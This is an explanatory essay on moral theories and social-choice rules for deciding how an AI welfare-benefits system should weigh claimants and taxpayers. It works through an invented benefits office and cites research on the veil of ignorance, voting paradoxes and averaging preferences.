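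The economist John Harsanyi provided the best-known mathematical argument for adding up benefits, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain and criticise. Suppose each person has a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much that person prefers them. Suppose also that everyone's preferences, and the AI system's, obey the standard axioms of rational choice, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Harsanyi proved that the system's score for an outcome must then be a weighted sum of people's scores:

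U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The weights (w) are the same for every outcome. The theorem doesn't determine what they should be, though Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. The theorem also requires everyone to have the same beliefs, and claimants and non-claimants may well disagree about how hard it is to overturn a refusal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that comparing one person's utility with another's needs a moral justification that the mathematics can't provide. The office's table involves such a comparison, because a week counts as equally valuable to a person with savings and a person without.

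Total benefit is also the easiest principle to program. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that this has much the same structure as utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. Rights are harder to build in, because gains to other people don't override them. An agency could therefore end up pursuing total benefit just because its software has to maximise a numerical reward.

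The public may not accept the result. *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality* reports experiments in which people mostly preferred an equal split of benefits to a larger total. They shifted considerably towards the best total when an equal split would have increased overall harm, and they were more willing to maximise the total when their own group gained. Taxpayers who support the cheapest process on grounds of total benefit may therefore be less impartial than they sound.

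### Extra weight for the worse off

Prioritarians also add up benefits, but they count a benefit for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. This makes the most difference when help is scarce. Suppose a housing service has one flat and three applicants:

| | Chance of a stable home next year without the flat | With the flat | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Ben | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
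| Cal | 80% | 95% | 15 points |

*Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) describes three rules that institutions use in such cases. Most American homelessness services choose the person in greatest need, who here is Ana. Some selective schools choose whoever will end up best off, which would be Cal. Emergency doctors with too few beds choose whoever will improve the most, which would be Ben. With only one flat to allocate, choosing Ben also produces the greatest total benefit. A prioritarian would choose Ana only if they gave an improvement for Ana more than twice the weight of an equal improvement for Ben.

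Putting need first can have a benefit that such a table doesn't show. Das gives the example of organ waiting lists, which usually put sicker patients first even though treating healthier patients earlier might produce better results overall. Treating healthier patients first would leave people feeling that society could abandon them.

In the invented office, the 50 people whom only the AI process rejects end up worse off than those it pays. If each week of income they lose counts for more than about 1.3 weeks of waiting saved by the others, the staff process is better than the AI process. The office doesn't need an exact weight, so it avoids the common objection to prioritarianism that any such weight is arbitrary. It only has to decide whether losing a year's income is at least a third worse, week for week, than waiting an extra month for it, and most people would probably say it is.

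The philosopher John Rawls went further with his difference principle, under which inequalities in income, wealth and the social conditions for self-respect are just only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this applies to AI in welfare because such systems help determine people's life chances. A system that makes the most disadvantaged worse off would then be unjust, however efficient it was. Gabriel also suggests the more demanding test of whether any other design would do more for them. An office would fail this test if it had shown only that the AI process was better than slow staff and had never considered the mixed process.

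Judging each process only by its worst-off person can't rank the office's three processes, because 100 people get nothing under all of them. The usual remedy is to break ties by comparing the next-worst-off person, and so on. The 101st person gets nothing under the AI process, a payment after eight weeks under the staff process, and a payment after six weeks under the mixed process, so the mixed process ranks first and the AI process last.

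The meaning of "worst-off" also matters. Rawls meant the social group with the poorest prospects, while the office counts whoever is unlucky in one decision. If the poorest applicants had simple claims that the AI nearly always approved, the AI process might be best for the poor as a group, even though it left 50 other people with nothing.

### A process that the office can justify to each person

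The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that people should live by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. This view is a form of contractualism, which bases morality on what people could agree to. Unlike maximizing total benefit, it requires the office to justify its choice to each applicant individually. An applicant's complaint against a process is how much better off they would have been under the alternative. On a simple version of the view, the office should choose the process for which the largest complaint from any applicant is smallest.

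If the office must choose between staff and the AI process, an applicant's largest possible complaint is four extra weeks of waiting under staff and the loss of a year's income under the AI process. The office should choose staff, even though the AI process has the greater total benefit by 800 weeks, because the 850 people it would pay sooner can't combine their complaints into one. When the mixed process is also available, the largest complaint is two weeks against the mixed process, four weeks against staff and 54 weeks against the AI process. Both principles then favour the mixed process.

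Supporters of the AI process can reply that nobody knows in advance who the 50 will be. If the errors fall at random, every applicant has an 85% chance of saving four weeks and a 5% chance of losing a year's payments. That is an average gain of 0.8 weeks each, so nobody has a complaint before the decisions.

However, errors don't usually fall at random. Suppose 200 applicants have irregular work histories and all 50 extra rejections fall on them, while the 100 unavoidable ones fall evenly on everyone. Each of the 200 would then lose 10.4 weeks on average, while each of the other 800 would gain 3.6. The overall gain is still 800 weeks, but the applicants with irregular work histories have a serious complaint before anyone has processed a claim. Even a random error leaves somebody without an income for a year, and telling that person the gamble was a good one may not be much of a justification.

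The main problem with judging a process by its largest complaint is that the number of people affected no longer matters. Imagine a fourth process in which staff check everything twice. It takes 16 weeks and wrongly rejects 99 people instead of 100. Compared with the staff process, one person gains 44 weeks and 900 people lose eight weeks each, or 7,200 weeks in total. The office would have to adopt the fourth process, because one complaint of 44 weeks is larger than any complaint of eight. Giving absolute priority to the worst-off has the same result. This seems wrong, especially as someone can lose their home after eight weeks without money. Largest complaints are probably better used as a warning that a good total includes a disaster for someone than as the only test.

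### Claims, and lotteries for what can't be divided

The philosopher John Broome argued in 1990 that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. For Broome, a claim is a reason to give someone something because it is owed to them, not just because it would do them good.

Every applicant to the hypothetical office has an equally strong claim to full payment. There is enough money for all of them, so each false rejection is unfair as well as harmful. The AI process is unfair to 150 people, while the other two processes are unfair to 100. Paying the remaining applicants sooner does not correct this unfairness.

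Housing can't be divided in the same way. In the earlier example, a service had 100 places for 60 people with high need, 80 with medium need and 60 with low need. If their claims have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, a weighted lottery would give them chances of 75%, 50% and 25%, filling 45, 40 and 15 places. Strict ranking would give them chances of 100%, 50% and 0%. The lottery can't satisfy everyone's claim, but it gives each person a chance in proportion to the strength of theirs.

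*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that applies Broome's view to AI, argues that fairness requires some randomness in the decision systems themselves. It argues that Broome's view is compelling because modern AI systems operate at large scale, share data, and create algorithmic monoculture, where many organisations use the same or similar software. A person whom one caseworker underrates may do better with another. But if four housing services use the same data and the same ranking, a person just below the cut-off is rejected by all four. With an independent 25% chance at each service, the same person would have about a 68% chance of getting at least one offer.

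In the lottery, 15 people with high need get nothing while 15 with low need get a home, which is hard to defend if the high-need group includes people who might die on the street. A service could house the most urgent cases first and hold a lottery for the remaining places. Lotteries are easier to justify between people with nearly equal scores, because the scores are rough measures. Das notes concerns about the validity of VI-SPDAT, a vulnerability score that homelessness services use, and a one-point difference on such a score may mean very little.

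Popular opinion is less of an obstacle to a housing lottery than it might seem. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing intensive care for newborns, respondents were asked whether a lifeboat should save five people or one. The overwhelming majority would save the five, though some egalitarian philosophers would toss a coin. This shows little about whether people would accept a lottery for housing, because a housing lottery fills all 100 places whoever wins, while the coin toss could lead to four more deaths.

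A lottery can also share out a burden such as fraud checks. Random checks would give every honest claimant the same chance of a delay. But to find as much fraud as DWP's advances model does, they would have to cover about three times as many people as the model flags.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls also proposed that people choose between principles by imagining themselves behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they will have in society. Since nobody can favour themselves, the choice should be fair to everyone. Rawls expected people to protect the worst-off, because anyone might turn out to be among them. Harsanyi expected them to maximise total well-being, because that gives the best average result to someone who is equally likely to be anybody.

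In the invented office, a person behind the veil could turn out to be any of the 1,000 applicants. By Harsanyi's reasoning, they would prefer the AI process to staff because it gains 0.8 weeks on average. A cautious person might refuse the AI process because of the 5% risk of losing a year's income. Both would prefer the mixed process to either staff or AI alone, since it gains 1.8 weeks on average and adds no risk. The veil removes self-interest but doesn't settle how much risk is reasonable.

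Experiments on the veil seem at first to support both philosophers. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) asked people what they would want if they did not know which of the affected people they would be. When the participants then faced an ordinary version of the same dilemma, they made more utilitarian choices than people who had not done the exercise. This happened in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars and a real choice between a more and a less effective charity. One version of the paper reports six experiments with 5,785 participants. The researchers ruled out several other explanations, including that participants had stuck close to their first answer.

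The veil can also overcome self-interest. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang et al., 2020) reports a study about who should get scarce medical care. Older participants ordinarily opposed favouring younger patients, but supported it after reasoning behind the veil.

Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, take their findings as support for consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. This calls for caution, because *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* found that people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several were no more impartial about things like giving to charity. The choice between real charities is therefore better evidence of impartial concern than the philosophical dilemma. Gabriel also points out, about learning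 ethics from people's choices in general, that people can be mistaken.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) got a result closer to Rawls's prediction. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, expecting a bonus for each tree. Some fields had more trees than others. An AI assistant could either collect as many trees as possible, which helped those with the best fields, or help the players with the worst fields. Some participants chose the assistant's principle before learning which field they had, and others afterwards.

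In the second study, which had 890 participants, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times higher behind the veil. If half of the people who knew their field had chosen that principle, about 72% of those behind the veil would have chosen it. The odds were 9.3 times higher in the first study, 2.2 times higher in a version where people played the game in real time, and 4.5 times higher when the researchers told people that the other players were bots. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only charts of the results, and found no significant effect of the veil. An agency that tries this should therefore explain the principles in words.

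People who chose behind the veil were also more likely to stand by their decision. After the game, participants moved to a new field and said which principle they would choose next time. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off now had a good field and would have earned more by switching. Of these, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Choosing behind the veil didn't make people who had chosen the largest total more likely to keep that principle (29%, compared with 33% of those who had known their field). The next round was hypothetical, so participants gave up no real money by keeping their principle.

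Weidinger and colleagues also asked people to explain their choices. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil of ignorance, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and even less for political views. This counts against the idea that people protect the worst-off only because they fear being among them.

The two sets of experiments don't necessarily conflict. In a choice between saving five lives and saving one, some people die either way, so comparing only the worst outcomes doesn't help people choose, and saving more people improves everyone's chances. In the harvesting game, the assistant only added to what people had, and the largest total went to people who already had the most. The invented office has features of both, because some people get nothing under every process, but more people get nothing under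 the AI process. We can't predict with much confidence from either set of experiments what people would choose there.

Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, but they mention earlier experiments by Frohlich and colleagues, which found support for mixtures that guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the total. For the office, such a rule would be to pay people as quickly as possible without wrongly rejecting anyone whom staff would have paid, which leads directly to the mixed process.

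### When people behind the veil misjudge claimants

People behind the veil can't favour themselves, but they don't learn what it is like to be anyone else. This hardly mattered in the harvesting game, because everybody could see how many trees each field would produce. But someone choosing a process for the office has to estimate how bad it is to lose a year's income or wait another month. Non-claimants may judge this badly, since in Dong and colleagues' experiments they mostly assumed that claimants shared their opinion.

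A mistake about the facts can change the result even if everyone is impartial and follows the same principle. Suppose a non-claimant believes that wrongly rejected people appeal successfully and lose only 20 weeks' payments. Behind the veil, they would calculate that the AI process saves 3,400 weeks and loses 1,000, a net gain of 2,400, and choose it over the mixed process. A claimant who knows that wrongly rejected people lose a year's payments would choose the mixed process. Non-claimants also valued speed more than claimants did in Dong and colleagues' third experiment, so their mistakes would probably favour a fast system.

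*Cultural theory and political philosophy* argues that the biases that affect people's other decisions also affect how they imagine themselves in someone else's place. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, similarly link reasoning behind the veil of ignorance to how easily people can see others' perspectives. But Huang and colleagues found that perspective-taking in general couldn't explain the veil's effect, so reasoning behind the veil does seem to do more than prompt people to consider other perspectives.

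People who misjudge claimants can therefore reason fairly behind the veil and still reach a bad answer. The best remedy is probably to correct their beliefs before they choose. This is consistent with Rawls's veil, which hides people's own circumstances but not general facts about society. An agency could tell participants how long refusals last, how many people win appeals, and how claimants weigh speed against accuracy, or put claimants on the panel to explain these things. It could then check whether non-claimants with this information make the same choices as claimants. If their choices still differed, the agency would know that either the veil had not removed the bias or the two groups disagreed about more than the facts.

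### A fair process instead of a true morality

Gabriel doubts that AI designers should look for the one correct moral theory. Every leading theory has implausible consequences in some cases, as the 16-week process showed for two of the principles above. Even if someone found the true theory, they couldn't prove it to everyone, because reasonable people disagree about what matters. Building it into a powerful system would impose it on people who disagree with it. Gabriel therefore thinks designers should look for principles that come from a fair process and that people can endorse despite their differences.

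Gabriel considers three ways of finding such principles: looking for values that people already share, choosing behind a veil of ignorance, and combining individual views by voting or a similar method. The first aims at what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but rule out only some actions, while rights to goods such as food and shelter give more guidance but have less support.

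People can also agree on a principle but disagree about what it means. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including justice and fairness, but differed about what these meant. Taxpayers and claimants would no doubt agree that a benefits system should be fair, but some would mean that it should apply the same rule to everybody, and others that it should not leave the poorest people worse off.

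The consensus in the invented office is more solid because people who care about total benefit, the worst-off or individual complaints can all support the mixed process without agreeing on why. They should look for such an option before arguing about principles, though not every conflict will have one.

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) criticise two popular accounts of AI alignment, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither gives enough guidance when several parties are involved, and that both ignore the need to justify a system to the people it affects. A fraud model could do what a ministry intends and still treat claimants in a way that no one could justify to them. Requiring the model to be helpful doesn't settle much either, since a stricter fraud threshold may help taxpayers but harm honest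 applicants.

Justification also requires openness. Gabriel's essay on justice argues that the public must be able to know and accept the principles behind institutions that shape their lives. Agencies and developers therefore have a duty to test welfare AI before using it and to explain in plain language how well it performs. They must also give a public reason for using it, so an agency couldn't defend a model just by showing that it made the agency's work easier.

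One objection is that a fair process also depends on values. Steingrüber and Baum made this point about democracy, and it applies to the veil of ignorance too, because someone has to decide whether people behind it should take risks or avoid them. This is a good objection to any claim that a process is neutral. But people often accept a result they dislike because they had a fair hearing, so agreeing on a process may still be easier than agreeing on an outcome.

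Existing methods may also fall short of a fair process. Schuster and Kilov's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) examines three: collecting moral judgements from the public, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and giving it a written list of principles. They argue that where people reasonably disagree, none of the three provides good enough evidence that the system's answers are right, or enough political legitimacy to act on them anyway.

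Even principles that everyone has accepted need interpretation. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely settle concrete cases, and cites evidence that in many of the comparisons used to train AI models, the principles conflict or favour neither answer. "Protect the worst-off", for example, doesn't determine whether the office should protect the poorest applicants from delay or the most unusual ones from rejection. Razeghi adds that many of these judgements can be seen only in how a system behaves in use, and that tests on other material can miss failures. An agency that approves a principle therefore still has to check the decisions the system makes under it.

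### Standards that fit the system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think designers focus too much on preferences. People form preferences from their values and circumstances, so a preference is useful evidence of what matters to someone, but an AI system shouldn't treat it as the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each system follow standards that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate and agree on those standards. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road even if its passenger would rather it didn't.

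A benefits office's job is to pay entitled people what they are due, on time, and to avoid paying others. A good caseworker doesn't refuse a valid claim because most voters would like to save the money. They also wouldn't refuse 50 valid claims to finish 850 others sooner, even if a survey showed that applicants would accept that risk on average. The rule that defines the mixed process, "a machine may not refuse anyone", fits this job well and is easy to explain.

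Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also distinguish between what makes a decision right and the procedure a system uses to reach it. An agency might believe that total benefit is what ultimately matters but still forbid automatic refusals because it can't measure their harm accurately enough to trust its totals. So people who disagree about ultimate principles can sometimes agree on a rule.

The most serious worry about this approach is that the stakeholders may never agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers can use standards that people would agree to if they bargained fairly, and that agreeing on a few standards is easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome. They add that people who disagree can each use their own system when it hardly affects outsiders. This last reply doesn't help much with welfare benefits, because the people who pay for the system and the people who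 depend on it have to share the same one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that disagreement is more dangerous in such cases.

A weakness of hypothetical agreement is that somebody has to work out what people would have agreed to. If officials do this, they may repeat the mistakes non-claimants made when guessing what claimants wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves call for institutions in which affected people can state their interests and hold developers accountable. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly looks to principles that come from fair public deliberation and that people actively endorse.

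Standards based on a role work best when everyone agrees what the role is. They rule out denying benefits to entitled people to save money, but they give much less guidance on fraud checks. A claimant may think the welfare office's main job is to help people, while a taxpayer may think protecting public money is just as important. Both are right about part of its job, but neither view determines how many honest people the office may delay to catch one more fraud.

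## Combining preferences into one rule

After an agency decides whose answers count, it must combine thousands of them into one decision, a step called aggregation. Suppose a poll asks people to score an AI system from 0 to 100, where 50 means neutral between it and the existing staff process. On average, non-claimants, who make up 80% of the public, score it 55, and claimants, the other 20%, score it 49. The overall average is 53.8 (0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 49), so an agency that uses the average to decide adopts the AI.

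The choice of rule can matter much more than the choice of weights. Non-claimants are 5 points above neutral and claimants only 1 point below, so claimants would need over 83% of the total weight to reverse the result. Each claimant would have to count for more than 20 non-claimants. But if the agency goes by the score of the least satisfied group, it rejects the AI, because the claimants' score of 49 is below the neutral 50.

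### Five rules for the same poll

The rules differ more clearly when the poll includes the mixed process, in which only staff may refuse a claim.

| | Non-claimants (80%) | Claimants (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff process | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| AI process | 55 | 49 | 53.8 |
| Mixed process | 53 | 52 | 52.8 |

**Averaging** picks the AI. It reflects how strongly people feel, so a small group that cares a great deal can outweigh a large one that hardly cares. But it also rewards exaggeration. If claimants scored the AI 29 instead of 49, its average would fall just below neutral. Non-claimants could respond by scoring it 100, and once everyone gives extreme scores, the average reflects only how many people are on each side.

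Using the median, or middle score, removes this incentive. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes three people rating a chatbot's answer. Two give it 6 out of 10, and the third thinks it deserves 3. The third person can lower the average from 5 to 4 by giving it 0 instead, but the median stays at 6. In the poll, though, the median is a non-claimant's score, so the agency would stop exaggeration by ignoring claimants.

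**Majority vote** also picks the AI, by 80 to 20. It protects the larger group and ignores how much anyone cares. Nobody gains by voting dishonestly when there are only two options, but with more, people may abandon a favourite that can't win, and officials can affect the result by how they list the options. Suppose 52% of voters want the AI and 48% want staff. If the ballot lists two nearly identical versions of the AI and its supporters split evenly, staff win with 48% against 26% for each version. Conitzer and colleagues make the same point with a restaurant whose two floors appear as separate options.

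**Borda count** uses each person's full ranking. With three options, a first choice gets 2 points, a second choice gets 1 and a last choice gets none. For every 100 people in the poll, the AI gets 160 points, the mixed process 120 and staff 20. If claimants were more than a third of the public, the mixed process would win even if most people ranked the AI first. Borda therefore protects large minorities by favouring options that most people find acceptable, but a minority of 20% is too small to benefit here.

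Adding a near-duplicate option can also change a Borda result. Suppose 60 people prefer staff to the AI and 40 prefer the AI, so staff win. A supplier then proposes a second, slightly worse version of the AI, which everyone ranks just below the first. Staff now get 120 points from their 60 supporters, but the original AI gets 60 points from those same people and 80 from its own 40 supporters, so it wins with 140.

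Developers may use Borda without realising it. To train chatbots, companies often ask people which of two answers is better, then fit a single model that scores every answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual method would rank answers exactly as Borda does if it had unlimited comparisons and the model could give each answer any score. Real models don't meet these conditions, so they only approximate Borda. An agency that pooled everyone's pairwise choices about applicants and fitted one model to them would also be using roughly Borda, probably without discussing the choice of voting rule.

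**Maximin** picks the option with the highest score from its least satisfied group. The lowest scores are 50 for staff, 49 for the AI and 52 for the mixed process, so the mixed process wins. Maximin protects a small group as much as a large one, which appeals to people who want to put the worst-off first. But the least satisfied group isn't always the worst-off. A claimant with no income might score a system 60 while a rich taxpayer scores it 20.

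Maximin can also depend on tiny differences. If 700 claimants had answered the poll, and their answers varied as much as in Dong and colleagues' British experiment, the margin of error would be about two points either way, so the true score could easily be above 50. Officials can change the result by splitting or merging groups, and respondents can change it by exaggerating. If non-claimants scored both alternatives 0, the AI's lowest score of 49 would be higher than the lowest score of either alternative.

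Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a family of formulas that runs from averaging to maximin:

W = (average of s^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

In this formula, s is each person's score and α is how much the agency dislikes inequality. The formula gives the ordinary average at α = 0 and the geometric mean at α = 1, and it approaches the lowest score as α grows. In the poll, the AI stays ahead of the mixed process until α reaches about 14, and above neutral until about 81. A moderate dislike of inequality doesn't change this ranking because the two groups' scores are so close. Sorensen and colleagues warn that people's scores may not be comparable, since one person's 49 may express more unhappiness than another's.

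**Group veto** keeps the staff process unless every group accepts the change. Claimants would block the AI and accept the mixed process. A veto protects each group against changes it dislikes, however much others would gain. But it doesn't help a group that needs the present system to change, and a group can try to win something else by threatening to block a change it likes.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

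In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, any rule for combining rankings that meets four reasonable demands makes one person a dictator. A dictator is someone whose preference between any two options becomes the group's preference, whatever anyone else wants. The first demand is that the rule must work for any rankings people might submit. Second, it must produce a complete and consistent group ranking, so that if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C. Third, if everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. Fourth, the group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how individuals rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

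An example with 23 voters from Conitzer and colleagues shows the difficulty. Here the options are the office's three processes.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | AI | Mixed | Staff |
| 4 | AI | Staff | Mixed |
| 9 | Mixed | Staff | AI |
| 4 | Staff | AI | Mixed |
| 2 | Staff | Mixed | AI |

Most voters prefer the AI to the mixed process (12 to 11), the mixed process to staff (13 to 10), and staff to the AI (15 to 8). These majority preferences form a cycle, so they don't produce a consistent group ranking. If officials hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, they can get any result by choosing the order. To get the AI, for example, they would first hold a vote between the mixed process and staff.

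Three well-known rules each pick a different winner. Borda picks staff, with 25 points against 24 for the mixed process and 20 for the AI. Instant runoff first eliminates staff, which has the fewest first choices, and the AI then beats the mixed process by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority in the circle, the AI's win over the mixed process, so the mixed process wins.

Borda breaks the independence condition. If two of the nine voters who like the mixed process best move staff from second place to last, staff fall to 23 points and the mixed process wins with 24, even though nobody has changed their mind about which of those two options is better. The two voters have a reason to do this even if they really prefer staff to the AI. But if five or more of the nine do it, the AI wins, which is the result they least wanted.

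Fair group decisions are possible despite Arrow's theorem. The theorem applies only when there are three or more options, so it doesn't rule out majority vote between two. Conitzer and colleagues say that with more options, the usual solution is to give up independence of irrelevant alternatives, as Borda and ranked pairs do. An agency can also use scores instead of rankings, if it is willing to compare one person's score with another's.

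The problem doesn't arise when people's preferences line up along a scale, as they may for fraud thresholds. If everyone has a favourite threshold and likes others less the further they are from it, majority preferences can't form a circle, and the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative. This identifies the threshold with majority support, but it gives no extra protection to people the system wrongly flags.

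A separate theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite shows that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards dishonest voting. An agency therefore can't choose a rule that is immune to manipulation, but it can ask which groups are organised enough to manipulate each rule and how much they would gain.

### How averaging weights can silence a minority

People can also vote on how a system should treat individual cases. An agency that ranks applicants for emergency help could estimate how much weight each member of the public gives each feature of a case, as WeBuildAI did, then average the weights. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) took this approach to the ethics of self-driving cars, using data from Moral Machine, a website where 1.3 million people made 18 million choices about whom a car should spare in an accident. (WeBuildAI instead had people's models vote by Borda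 count.)

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) show in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that averaging preferences gives a fifth of the population less than a fifth of the influence, and sometimes almost none.

With two features, a person's weights can be drawn as an arrow whose direction shows how the person balances the two. The arrow's length doesn't matter, because doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged. If the differences between cases are equally likely to point in any direction, two people agree on a share of comparisons equal to 1 − angle/180°, where the angle is between their arrows. People whose arrows are 90° apart therefore agree half the time, and people with opposite arrows never agree.

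Suppose the two features are years of past work and number of children, each measured relative to the average applicant. 80% of stakeholders would rank applicants only by years of work, longest first, so their arrow points at 0°. The other 20% would put applicants with the shortest work histories first and give a little weight to children, so their arrow points at 170°. The two groups disagree on about 94% of comparisons.

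The average of the two arrows points at 3.3°. The resulting rule agrees with the majority on 98% of comparisons and with the minority on about 7%, most of which are comparisons where everyone agreed. When the groups disagree, the rule matches the minority's preference only 2% of the time. Because the arrows are nearly opposite, the minority's arrow mainly cancels out part of the majority's, so the average is shorter but points in almost the same direction as the majority's arrow.

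The effect is much weaker when people disagree less. If the minority's arrow pointed at 90°, the minority would win about 16% of disputes, fairly close to its 20% share of the population.

Dishonest answers can make the outcome worse for the minority. In the example, the minority could claim that its arrow points at about 104°, which would raise its agreement with the rule from 7% to 14%. But Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that brings the average exactly back to its own true view. In any stable outcome, where neither group could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. Members of a group don't need to coordinate if they know the groups' sizes and where the average points.

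Sometimes no stable outcome exists, and each group would keep having a reason to change its answer. With a minority of 20%, this happens when the groups' true arrows are more than about 165° apart, as they are here.

Feffer and colleagues also consider two alternatives. The first is to take the median of each weight, which is stable, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The second is to pick one person at random and use that person's weights. This gives the minority a 20% chance of deciding, and nobody has a reason to lie. However, one unusual person's views could then determine how a national benefit runs for years. Drawing a new person for every case would avoid that, but two applicants with identical circumstances could then be treated differently for no reason an official could explain.

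### The angular mean

In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) found a fixed rule that treats minorities better. Their rule, the angular mean, averages directions instead of weights. It is the direction with the smallest total squared angle to everyone's arrows, counting each group by its size. In the example, it is 34°, which is 20% of the way from 0° to 170°.

| | Direction | Agrees with majority | Agrees with minority | Disputes won by minority |
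|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.3° | 98% | 7% | 2% |
| Angular mean | 34° | 81% | 24% | 20% |

Baharav and colleagues prove that, with any number of groups and features, each group agrees with the angular mean on a share of comparisons at least as large as its share of the population. A group that makes up 20% of the population agrees with it on at least 20% of comparisons. This was surprising because a fixed rule has to weigh features the same way in every case.

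The proof assumes that the differences between cases are equally likely to point in any direction. This is doubtful for benefits, where low income, poor health and irregular work often go together, although the angular mean also did well in the researchers' tests with other distributions. The proof also assumes that the agency knows everyone's true weights, but surveys only estimate them. People can still gain by lying. If the majority in the example reported −9° instead of 0°, the angular mean would move to about 27° and the minority's agreement would fall from 24% to 20%.

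The guarantee also covers a group only if its members want exactly the same weights. Otherwise each person is guaranteed only their individual share, which is tiny in a large population.

Baharav and colleagues tested how much the choice of rule matters in practice, using weights estimated from real people in three earlier projects. They then made disagreement more extreme by keeping only the two features that divided people most. The table shows their results, converted to the approximate share of comparisons on which the least represented person agreed with the rule.

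| | Food donations (19 people) | Kidney patients (404 people) | Self-driving cars (137 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, either mean | 58% | 33% | 81% |
| Two features, arithmetic mean | 10% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Two features, angular mean | 15% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Two features, Proportional Sequential Borda | 30% | 19% | 22% |

With all the features, the arithmetic and angular means were almost identical because people's views were fairly similar. An agency should therefore measure how much its stakeholders disagree before debating which mean to use. With only two features, the angular mean did better than the arithmetic mean, but in two of the three cases the least represented person still agreed with it very rarely.

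Proportional Sequential Borda did best. It ranks a batch of cases one place at a time, and after each choice it gives less weight to the people whose preferences were met. No fixed set of weights can guarantee proportional treatment within every batch, though the shortfall shrinks as batches get larger. Under Proportional Sequential Borda, however, an applicant's position can depend on who else applied that week.

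In the example, the angular mean satisfies both groups' numerical entitlements by relying heavily on something that neither group thinks is very important. The majority gives no weight to children, and the minority gives them about a sixth as much weight as work history, but the rule at 34° gives them about two-thirds as much. That is hard to justify to an applicant without children, and everyone might find a negotiated compromise easier to accept.

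### Which kinds of pluralism suit a public rule

Designers can try to build a system that reflects several views instead of combining everyone's views into one answer. Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways for a language model to do this. Under Overton pluralism, the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. Under steerable pluralism, it answers from whatever perspective someone specifies. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

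Distributional pluralism is a poor way to decide claims. If 80% of the public would approve a certain kind of claim and 20% would refuse it, the system would refuse one in five such claims at random. Sorensen and colleagues accept that this variation is undesirable where a system's behaviour needs tight control. Distributional pluralism is more useful for predicting how a population would answer a survey, but they found that chatbot training usually made models worse at such predictions. An agency shouldn't assume that a chatbot asked to imitate claimants will reproduce the spread of their opinions.

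Overton pluralism can't decide a claim either, since an applicant needs one answer. It would suit a model that gives advice, though. The model could set out the reasonable arguments for several fraud thresholds before a minister chooses one, or explain a claimant's options without choosing one for them.

Steerable pluralism is the best fit for decisions, because an agency can adopt a policy and require the system to follow it. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) makes this connection for organisations with different policies, and stresses that a model should apply the policy instead of just imitating its results. In one area it tested, models were about equally accurate even though they differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's reasoning, so checking outcomes alone could miss a system that was following the wrong policy. But someone still has to choose the policy, so steerability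 doesn't remove the need for aggregation.

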